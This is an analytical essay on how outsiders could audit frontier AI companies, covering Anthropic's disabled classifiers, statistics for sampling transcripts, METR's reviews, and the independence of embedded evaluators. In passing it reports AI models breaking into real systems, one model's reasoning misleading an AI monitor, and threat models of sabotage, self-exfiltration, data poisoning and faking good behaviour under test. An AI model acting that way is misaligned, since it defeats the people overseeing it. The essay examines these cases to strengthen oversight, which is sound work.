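Outside reports can reveal incidents that a company has missed. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that the route had been open for several weeks. An auditor who measured only response time would judge the company too favorably. A better audit would record when each incident began, when the company learned of it and who discovered it, then compare that log with reports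 from contractors, customers and affected companies.

Near misses belong in the log as well. Anthropic's August report disclosed, among other failures, agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz thought moderately better of the company after reading it, provided Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst incidents. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to disclose them all. An auditor with the full log could check for omissions, and could also judge whether Anthropic was right to entirely redact an incident that Claude's review had rated among the most informative about the models' alignment.

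Interviews with staff are the best way to find out whether written procedures match what people do. The company could influence the interviews by choosing who speaks or having a lawyer sit in. Employees may also censor themselves without being told to. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* cites a study in which groups behaved dishonestly when they shared the rewards, which could apply to employees who own stock. The paper also warns that if reviewers examine internal messages, staff may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace.

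It would help if the auditor chose the interviewees, some of them at random, and offered a confidential way to report concerns. The company would have to release employees from any confidentiality agreements that prevented them from speaking. Even then, an interview shows what one person believes, so the auditor should look for emails from the time or speak to former employees. An auditor can also ask the company itself specific questions, although the company has time to prepare its answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on answers to more than two dozen such questions about the risk report.

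### One commitment from clause to release

An auditor can combine these records by following one promise from the framework to the product. Anthropic's promise to put stronger protections, called ASL-3, on models past a certain danger threshold is a good example because much of the documentation is public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests the company ran on Claude Opus 4 before release, in line with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* quotes the company's announcement that it was applying the protections as a precaution.

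| Step | What happened with Claude Opus 4 | Document the auditor wants | What a gap could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | The policy required ASL-3 protections for models past a threshold | The policy in force that day, with internal guidance | Nobody can tell which promise applied |
| Threshold | It concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A written rule, dated before the tests, for which results would count as crossing it | The company fitted the threshold to the results |
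| Test | Anthropic tested the model before release | The test plan and full logs, including abandoned runs | The company ran weak tests or reported selected ones |
| Result | Anthropic had not established whether the model crossed the threshold | The capability assessment, with drafts and dissents | Someone softened the finding |
| Decision | Anthropic activated the protections as a precaution | The signed approval and what the signatories read | The decision came late or lacked important evidence |
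| Release | Anthropic released the model with the protections in May 2025 | Settings for every route by which people could reach the model | Some routes lacked the protections |

The public record looks fairly good up to the decision, but there was a problem with the last step, applying the protections. These included classifiers, programs that block attempts to get help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and give feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic.

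Whether this broke Anthropic's commitment depends on whether the policy covered contractors' use, which the auditor would also have to determine. Either way, an auditor who checked only the signed decision would have missed the problem. Comparing the number of exchanges the classifiers processed with the number the models handled could have exposed it, because the classifiers would have processed far fewer.

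Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, had appendices on monitoring and on the security of its models, but Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A reviewer could have verified every statement in the report without finding this gap. Anthropic concluded that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

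A missing document doesn't prove a breach, because staff may have done the work without recording it. An auditor should treat a refusal to hand over a document more severely. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company denies access without adequate justification, the auditor should infer that the evidence would have been unfavourable.

### What a sample can rule out

Nobody can read 133 million exchanges, so an auditor would have to sample. Suppose the auditor draws 300 records at random and finds no breach. If 1% of all records contained a breach, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be about 4.9% (0.99³⁰⁰). The sample therefore rules out a breach rate above about 1%, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean records rule out a rate above 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

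Sampling records is useful for checking routine duties, such as obtaining a signature before each internal release, but much less useful for rare and severe events. A one percent sample of 133 million exchanges contains 1.33 million records, but an auditor would need about 3 million clean records to rule out a rate above one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor would recognise a breach. As in financial auditing, if the company picked the 300 records, the auditor can't draw conclusions from them about the rest.

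Even a random sample provides no information about records that had no chance of selection. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 conversations for each of Stanford, Oxford and METR. The conversations came from a fixed window in April and May and included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. Despite their size, these samples can't show how those customers used the models, or how anyone used them outside that window.

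In its own investigation of the contractor traffic, Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message the contractors sent in the affected period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the other 440 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to misuse a model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

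Reading all 62 was sensible, but the check of 30 is weaker evidence. If staff drew those 30 from the 378 exercise transcripts and found no real misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be real misuse, at 95% confidence. Neither check shows what Sonnet 5 failed to flag. An auditor could measure that by inserting transcripts with known problems and counting how many the model flags.

### Anthropic's transcript searches

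Knowing where to look is a different problem, as Anthropic's search for incidents in which its models reached the real internet shows. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after using AI agents to search the roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Searching them all was the right approach, because the three incidents comprised only six runs, and a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of them.

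But the company hadn't found all the relevant transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR's investigation, it discovered another set from runs with internet access. This set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. Checking the original 141,000 transcripts more thoroughly would not have revealed it.

Members of Congress had raised this issue in a letter of August 10, complaining that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, the office listed questions the company had not fully answered, including which period, models and types of evaluation the search covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

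Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. The larger set included many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and logs from subordinate agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

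This is much better evidence than the July search, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of the method. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also designed the method after seeing these four incidents, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar kinds would be. Since Mythos 5's reasoning had misled one AI monitor, an auditor should check whether it could also mislead Claude as a reviewer.

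An auditor could learn a little by drawing a random sample from the 472 million transcripts that the first scan discarded. If a sample of 3,000 were all clean, the rate of missed incidents could still be as high as one in a thousand, or 472,000 transcripts. The auditor would learn more by inserting a few hundred disguised incidents before the scan.

The request for records was useful before METR reviewed any, because preparing them led Anthropic to find its own omission. An auditor should therefore first ask for a description of the whole collection, including what the company left out and why, and only then ask for a sample.

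### How deep a review goes

How much of this evidence an auditor sees depends on the terms of the review. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* sets out three packages for a compliance review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
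| Method | Grade the framework's clauses as written | Test a light set of controls | Test a comprehensive set of controls |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Shared privately with key stakeholders | Nothing | A summary report | Detailed results |
| If the company is in breach | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
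| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The controls resemble those that financial auditors test. Suppose a framework requires a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) to remain accurate after release. The company might implement this through a quarterly review of possible threats, a meeting after each release, and two named employees who watch for changes. The reviewer then tests a random sample of such controls. This is easier than grading compliance with the original clause, but a company could hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case.

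Another method is to grade how mature each process is, from improvised to fully optimised, and compare the grade with a target. This suits complicated processes but is expensive to set up, and companies rarely use it to assess compliance.

Under the minimalist package, the reviewer sees no logs and the public learns only that the review happened. That review would almost certainly have missed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers. The comprehensive package would have had a better chance, but even a thorough yearly review could have missed the gap, because the classifiers were off for eleven months and the problem could have begun after one review and ended before the next.

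Different kinds of evidence also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that findings about a model's behaviour expire fastest, because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who makes decisions last longest. A yearly interview with the board may be enough, but safeguards need testing far more often.

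Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safeguards on or off; company statements; a few interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; hidden models; any deliberate concealment |
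| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to models' internals; samples of logs; compute and decision records; interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting and broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
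| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon. They want every frontier developer to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit and the leading companies to move to AAL-2 soon.

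Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 seems especially valuable, because the auditor gathers direct evidence instead of relying mainly on the company's statements. But an AAL-2 audit still depends on the sampled areas being representative. They would not have been representative if an auditor had tested Anthropic's classifiers on public traffic but not on the contractors' platforms.

Giving auditors deeper access creates a security risk. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* describes an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later exploited it to reach sensitive data belonging to the bank Capital One. AI companies can reduce this risk by making auditors work on company premises and recording which files they open. These restrictions also need limits, because a company that watches every search can work out what the auditor suspects.

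### Starting a track record

A company can start a track record by writing down forecasts now for someone else to score later. One of the examples in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* is a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At the highest level of maturity, a reviewer could recalculate the company's accuracy using Brier scores.

A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a company gives each of 20 safety failures a 10% chance of happening within six months, and six of them happen. Its average score is 0.25 ((6 × 0.9² + 14 × 0.1²) / 20). A forecaster who said 50% every time would also have scored 0.25. If the company had said 30% for each failure, it would have scored 0.21.

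The forecasts should be about questions that will be settled fairly soon. A company could estimate the chance that outside testers will defeat a safeguard within 100 hours, that its next model will cross a threshold, or that it will discover another unmonitored route to its models. Someone outside the company should hold dated copies of all the forecasts and judge whether each came true, so that the company can't publish only its successes. The outsider should also choose some of the questions, because a company could otherwise score well by predicting things that were never in doubt.

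Existing documents can provide the first entries. In its pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had the company complete a checklist to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. A later auditor could check whether those answers were correct. Anthropic has also raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low.

An auditor could also record whether each correction makes the company look better or worse. Anthropic's July account of the hacking incidents made the models' behaviour look more innocent than its later analysis did. But when Anthropic corrected its fuller account in September, both changes made the incidents look milder. A malicious software package had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and a model had broken into one neighbouring system, not several. If a company's errors nearly always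 favoured it, an auditor would have reason to discount its next report.

Auditors need a track record as well. They could start building one by having two teams audit the same company without seeing each other's work. Suppose the first team finds 20 problems and the second finds 15, ten of which are the same. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 are about half of the total. That suggests there are about 30 problems, of which the teams found 25 and missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to notice the same obvious problems and miss the same subtle ones. Using teams with different training would make the estimate more reliable.

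The other way to test an auditor is to plant errors in a copy of a company's records. An oversight body could remove an approval, alter a test result and insert a transcript of an unreported incident, then see what the auditor finds. An auditor who caught 14 of 20 planted errors would have a detection rate of 70%, although with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The company shouldn't choose the errors, since it could make them easy to find for an auditor it liked.

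Planted errors are especially practical for testing AI systems that search transcripts, because a tester can insert thousands at little cost and vary how well the errors are hidden. Duplicate audits are more expensive. A second AAL-1 audit would add an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, so an oversight body might commission one for only a few randomly chosen companies each year. Auditors would not know in advance which audits would be repeated, as with the surprise measurements in Gujarat.

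## What outside reviewers have found so far, and on what terms

METR published seven reviews and assessments of AI companies' risks between October 2025 and November 2026, and they are a good record of what outside review achieves. Six of the seven concerned only Anthropic. Five were reviews of its risk reports, so METR had to say whether it believed the company's argument that the risk was low, which is harder to judge than whether the company followed its own procedures.

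METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all five times, but it became much less satisfied with the evidence Anthropic offered. In November 2026, it could show readers less than half of the evidence that had persuaded it most.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Limits on what readers saw | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers, staff interviews | Small redactions in Anthropic's report, which METR judged reasonable | Risk low; evidence good enough overall |
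| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Redactions in Anthropic's report | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The report and some internal evidence | Anthropic only summarized much of its internal evidence | Risk very low; the report's evidence inadequate |
| May 2026 | AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models, their written reasoning, internal evidence | Companies approved the use of non-public evidence | Six findings on whether agents could cause harm, and might |
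| October 2026 | Misalignment at Anthropic | The internal version of the risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither | Risk probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| November 2026 (two reports) | Automated AI research at Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | Risk low; early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

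### The pilot review of 2025

In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen. A model might, for example, hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, poison the data used to train later models, or copy itself out of the company and run on its own.

Anthropic's case depended on three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work; it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

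METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on private material from Anthropic, including the unredacted report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of important assumptions.

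Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the risk report, which gave readers an outside opinion on passages they could not see. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found that the cuts were small, were marked where they occurred, and protected commercial secrets or guarded against misuse. It judged that only the cuts about differences between models mattered to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of what it had removed there.

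METR disagreed with parts of the reasoning. For example, Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because the company would then trust it with less work. METR replied that a model might still mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that it would not need to write down, so Anthropic's tests might miss it. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models, and did not think it led to a significant risk of sabotage.

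Anthropic fixed many of the problems before it published the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published version lists 12, three of them significant. Anthropic made more than 11 corrections, because some of the 12 issues were new and it had dealt with points that METR raised in conversation.

This made the report better, but it also removed evidence about how reliable Anthropic's work is before outsiders check it. The final review shows the 12 issues that remained but gives only the number of earlier ones. METR also acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

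### Reviewing the original as well as the revision

METR dealt with the first of these problems in its next review. Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 between February 11 and March 3, 2026, and METR (2026) published a review of each version. METR recommends reading the review of the February version, which covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both reviews kept the original criticism public even if Anthropic improved its work in response.

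METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can pass an alignment assessment without being safe. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which made it suspect there was more.

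METR was more confident in its conclusion because, by the time of its review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence has the advantage of not coming from Anthropic, but it did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. It is also weaker for sabotage than for most other risks, because those weeks would also have passed without a visible incident if the model had successfully planted a flaw in Anthropic's code.

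METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research was harsher. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people give badly calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

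If a survey asked 20 randomly chosen employees and they all gave the same answer, up to about 14% of all employees could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Even a unanimous survey would measure only what employees believe, which could be wrong.

METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up AI research enough to be dangerous before automating it completely.

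If METR had relied only on Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. A compliance reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic published the risk report its policy required, but would have had no reason to examine the survey.

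The redactions were also harder to judge this time. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific cuts. METR's updated review (2026) notes that the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, and gave readers only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this material but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Unlike blacked-out passages, summaries don't show readers how much is missing.

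### Four companies in one assessment

When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it was responding to an argument the company had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risk of rogue deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rogue deployment means AI agents operating inside a company without its permission. METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

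The evidence on means included eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to imitate sunlight. In another test, agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Some of the tasks that agents could complete would take people weeks. For motive, METR (2026) plotted incidents of misbehaviour by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended.

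The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR then prepared a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. This gave each company a chance to hold back evidence after seeing how METR had interpreted it. METR partly addressed this problem by stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

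That statement is very valuable if readers trust METR, and it takes little effort to make. Readers could expect a similar one from any reviewer who accepts redactions. A reviewer who could not honestly make it would have to say so, and a company might find that more embarrassing than the missing evidence.

This assessment covered only February 16 to March 16, 2026. That summer, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face while nobody was monitoring it, as described earlier. An assessment of the models and monitoring in use in March would not necessarily apply to a new model in July.

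### Agreement because the models were limited

By October 2026, METR still agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, but for a less reassuring reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

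A year earlier, METR had found Anthropic's evidence, taken as a whole, rigorous enough to support its conclusion. Anthropic's models had since become far more capable, which made their safety harder to argue for. A company can easily argue that a model is safe when it can't reliably work alone for an hour. Once the model can work alone for a day, the company has to argue that it wouldn't use that time to do serious harm, and nobody has a good method for establishing that.

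An argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited also becomes less reliable as the models improve. If a company's models improve every few months, a finding in July that they were too weak to be dangerous is a poor guide to whether they are dangerous the following January.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement should reassure anyone. Suppose a reader is initially 80% sure that the risk is low, and that an assessment returns "low" in 95% of low-risk cases. If it would also return "low" in 80% of high-risk cases, a finding of "low" would raise the reader's confidence only to 83%. If it would make that mistake in only 20% of high-risk cases, the finding would raise the reader's confidence to 95%.

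Anthropic could veto publication of this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions. After hearing from the company, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved a point of method, but changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from the internal risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto. In the pilot, by contrast, METR had found that the cuts did not make the public version very misleading.

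### Deep access and a majority of the best evidence missing

On November 5, METR published two reports based on much deeper access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the corresponding part of the August risk report. Anthropic gave METR a private version of that risk report and extensive other internal data.

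METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". It did not claim that the models had definitely crossed it. A compliance review limited to procedure would leave out this kind of finding. The finding also concerns a decision that models had not crossed a threshold, and auditors should examine those decisions most closely.

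Readers can't easily check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the acceleration assessment and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic left METR free to state its conclusions. Some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because detailed evidence about how a company uses AI to speed up its research could well help a competitor do the same, and faster competitors could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the cuts would also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and a reader can't tell which motive explains a particular cut.

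METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are.

But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about it. Expert judgment and second opinions matter most in such cases. A reader could reasonably have taken METR's word for a count of approved releases, but another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from this evidence, and the redactions prevent other experts from examining it.

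Ajeya Cotra had described this danger in September. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would then have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgment on difficult scientific questions. Cotra thinks this would let companies learn in detail how their competitors handle safety problems, let scientists outside the industry join the debate, and let everyone judge whether the evaluators were any good.

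Cotra thinks METR came close to this in its August investigation of the hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra believes a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the people who worked on them. The November assessment was much further from that standard. METR knew more about Anthropic's systems than in any earlier review of the company, and readers had to take more of its judgment on trust.

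Shallower access would not necessarily be better, because under the October terms METR might never have seen the evidence that made a crossed threshold seem plausible. A company could reduce the problem by letting a second, separately chosen group read the redacted evidence and publish whether it agreed. It could also ask the reviewer to say publicly whether each type of redaction was justified, as Anthropic did in the pilot, which is most useful when the redactions are large.

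### The terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement on October 15, a month after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised it. Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

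EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, which is a clear improvement on the terms of the misalignment review. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

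Limiting redactions to agreed categories restrains a company only if someone else can reject its interpretation of them. A category such as "information that could help competitors" might cover nearly anything interesting about how a lab works. METR describes an even broader right in the November assessment, to redact any non-public information. That assessment may have had different terms, or the agreed categories may be so wide that they permit almost the same redactions.

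Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. It hopes evaluators will close the gap between what a company knows about its systems and what outsiders know. It thinks evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how a model can fake good behaviour during tests, and independence, which means they should not own shares in the company or depend on it.

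Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, was more cautious on the day of the announcement. Her company was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work. According to EconoTimes, she said that access isn't enough, because reviewers who use inconsistent methods produce results that are hard to compare. Reviewers can also miss a risk if they test a model without the software around it, since better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

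### Whether METR is independent enough

A month before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check at all. The essay is angry and sometimes attributes bad motives without much evidence, but several of its factual points are good.

Gyges's main complaint is about personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

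METR is also less financially separate from AI companies than it first appears. It refuses cash from them for its services but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges points out is the main thing the companies sell. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme was funded by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose own main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

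It is hard to know how much this matters. If the $10 million is part of the roughly $71 million that METR raised in six months, it is about a seventh of that, and METR could survive without it. Donors who fund AI safety research may also prefer a strict evaluator to a lenient one, even if they own shares in the company. But financial auditors must avoid the appearance of a conflict as well as actual bias, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a conflict has affected the work.

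In its published reviews, METR wrote that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequate, that its case on misalignment was far from adequate, and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold. A reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out at least some of this. But METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion in all five reviews. The risk may really have been low every time. It's also possible that a reviewer with friends at the company would criticize its methods freely and hesitate only over the conclusion that would cause serious trouble. The reviews would look the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

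Staffing is a simpler problem. METR had about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, and Anthropic employs thousands. Six evaluators can't watch all those people, let alone their AI agents. They could still assess a well-chosen question, and very small teams have found weaknesses. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result.

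Those exercises also produced unusually solid evidence. An attack that gets past a monitor proves that the monitor has a weakness, however independent the attacker is. But when a small team finds nothing, that proves very little about whether problems exist. This limits incident reporting, which Amodei lists among the duties of embedded evaluators, because six people would hear about most incidents only if someone at Anthropic told them or they happened to look in the right place.

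Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because they work for the government, but METR's staff know they could lose their access if they make themselves unwelcome. Gyges considers this the least important objection, but it seems at least as serious as the one about personal ties, because it would remain even if Anthropic replaced METR with strangers.

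The October terms partly address this by giving Anthropic no veto, so it can't suppress a report after METR has written it. But a company can still decline to invite the same evaluator back, and an evaluator who expects to need access next year may soften this year's findings without being asked. Anthropic has acknowledged that the arrangement needs outside support, and has set a target date of December 15, 2026, for proposing how governments could help with the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

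### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

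The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

No outsider has published the evidence needed to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly true. An employee can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company had a right to protect. OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors five weeks later, so it was not refusing to deal with METR in general.

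The effect on other employees may not depend much on who is right. An OpenAI employee deciding how frankly to answer an evaluator now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs and that one of them connects this with METR, and may well choose to say less. The evaluator would not be able to tell, because an employee who holds back looks much like one who has nothing to report.

Clear rules would protect both sides. A company could agree with an evaluator in advance on what staff may share, name someone to settle doubtful cases quickly, and promise not to punish anyone who follows the rules. The evaluator could then report how often the company refused permission. Without such rules, the company interprets its confidentiality policy after the conversation, when it already knows whether it liked what the employee said.

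### What the companies changed

Anthropic has readily corrected its documents. It addressed about half of the issues METR listed in the pilot, and METR expected it to update the public versions of both reports METR reviewed in spring 2026. Anthropic also acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that preparing material for METR led it to a hacking incident its own search had missed.

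OpenAI has also responded to METR's recommendations about the experiments it used to assess the risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR published details of the recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in October 2025.

The deeper problems have lasted longer than easily fixed errors such as a miscounted survey response, partly because nobody yet knows how to prove that a capable model has no hidden goals. In the pilot, METR doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal a model's unwritten reasoning about whether someone was testing it. In March 2026 it recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. By October it still considered the company's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Anthropic may have worked hard on these problems while the models improved faster than the methods for checking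 them.

These examples also come mostly from METR's and Anthropic's own accounts, and they concern a company that volunteered for more review than its competitors. They are weak evidence about how a reluctant company would behave.

### How far the reviews escape the circularity

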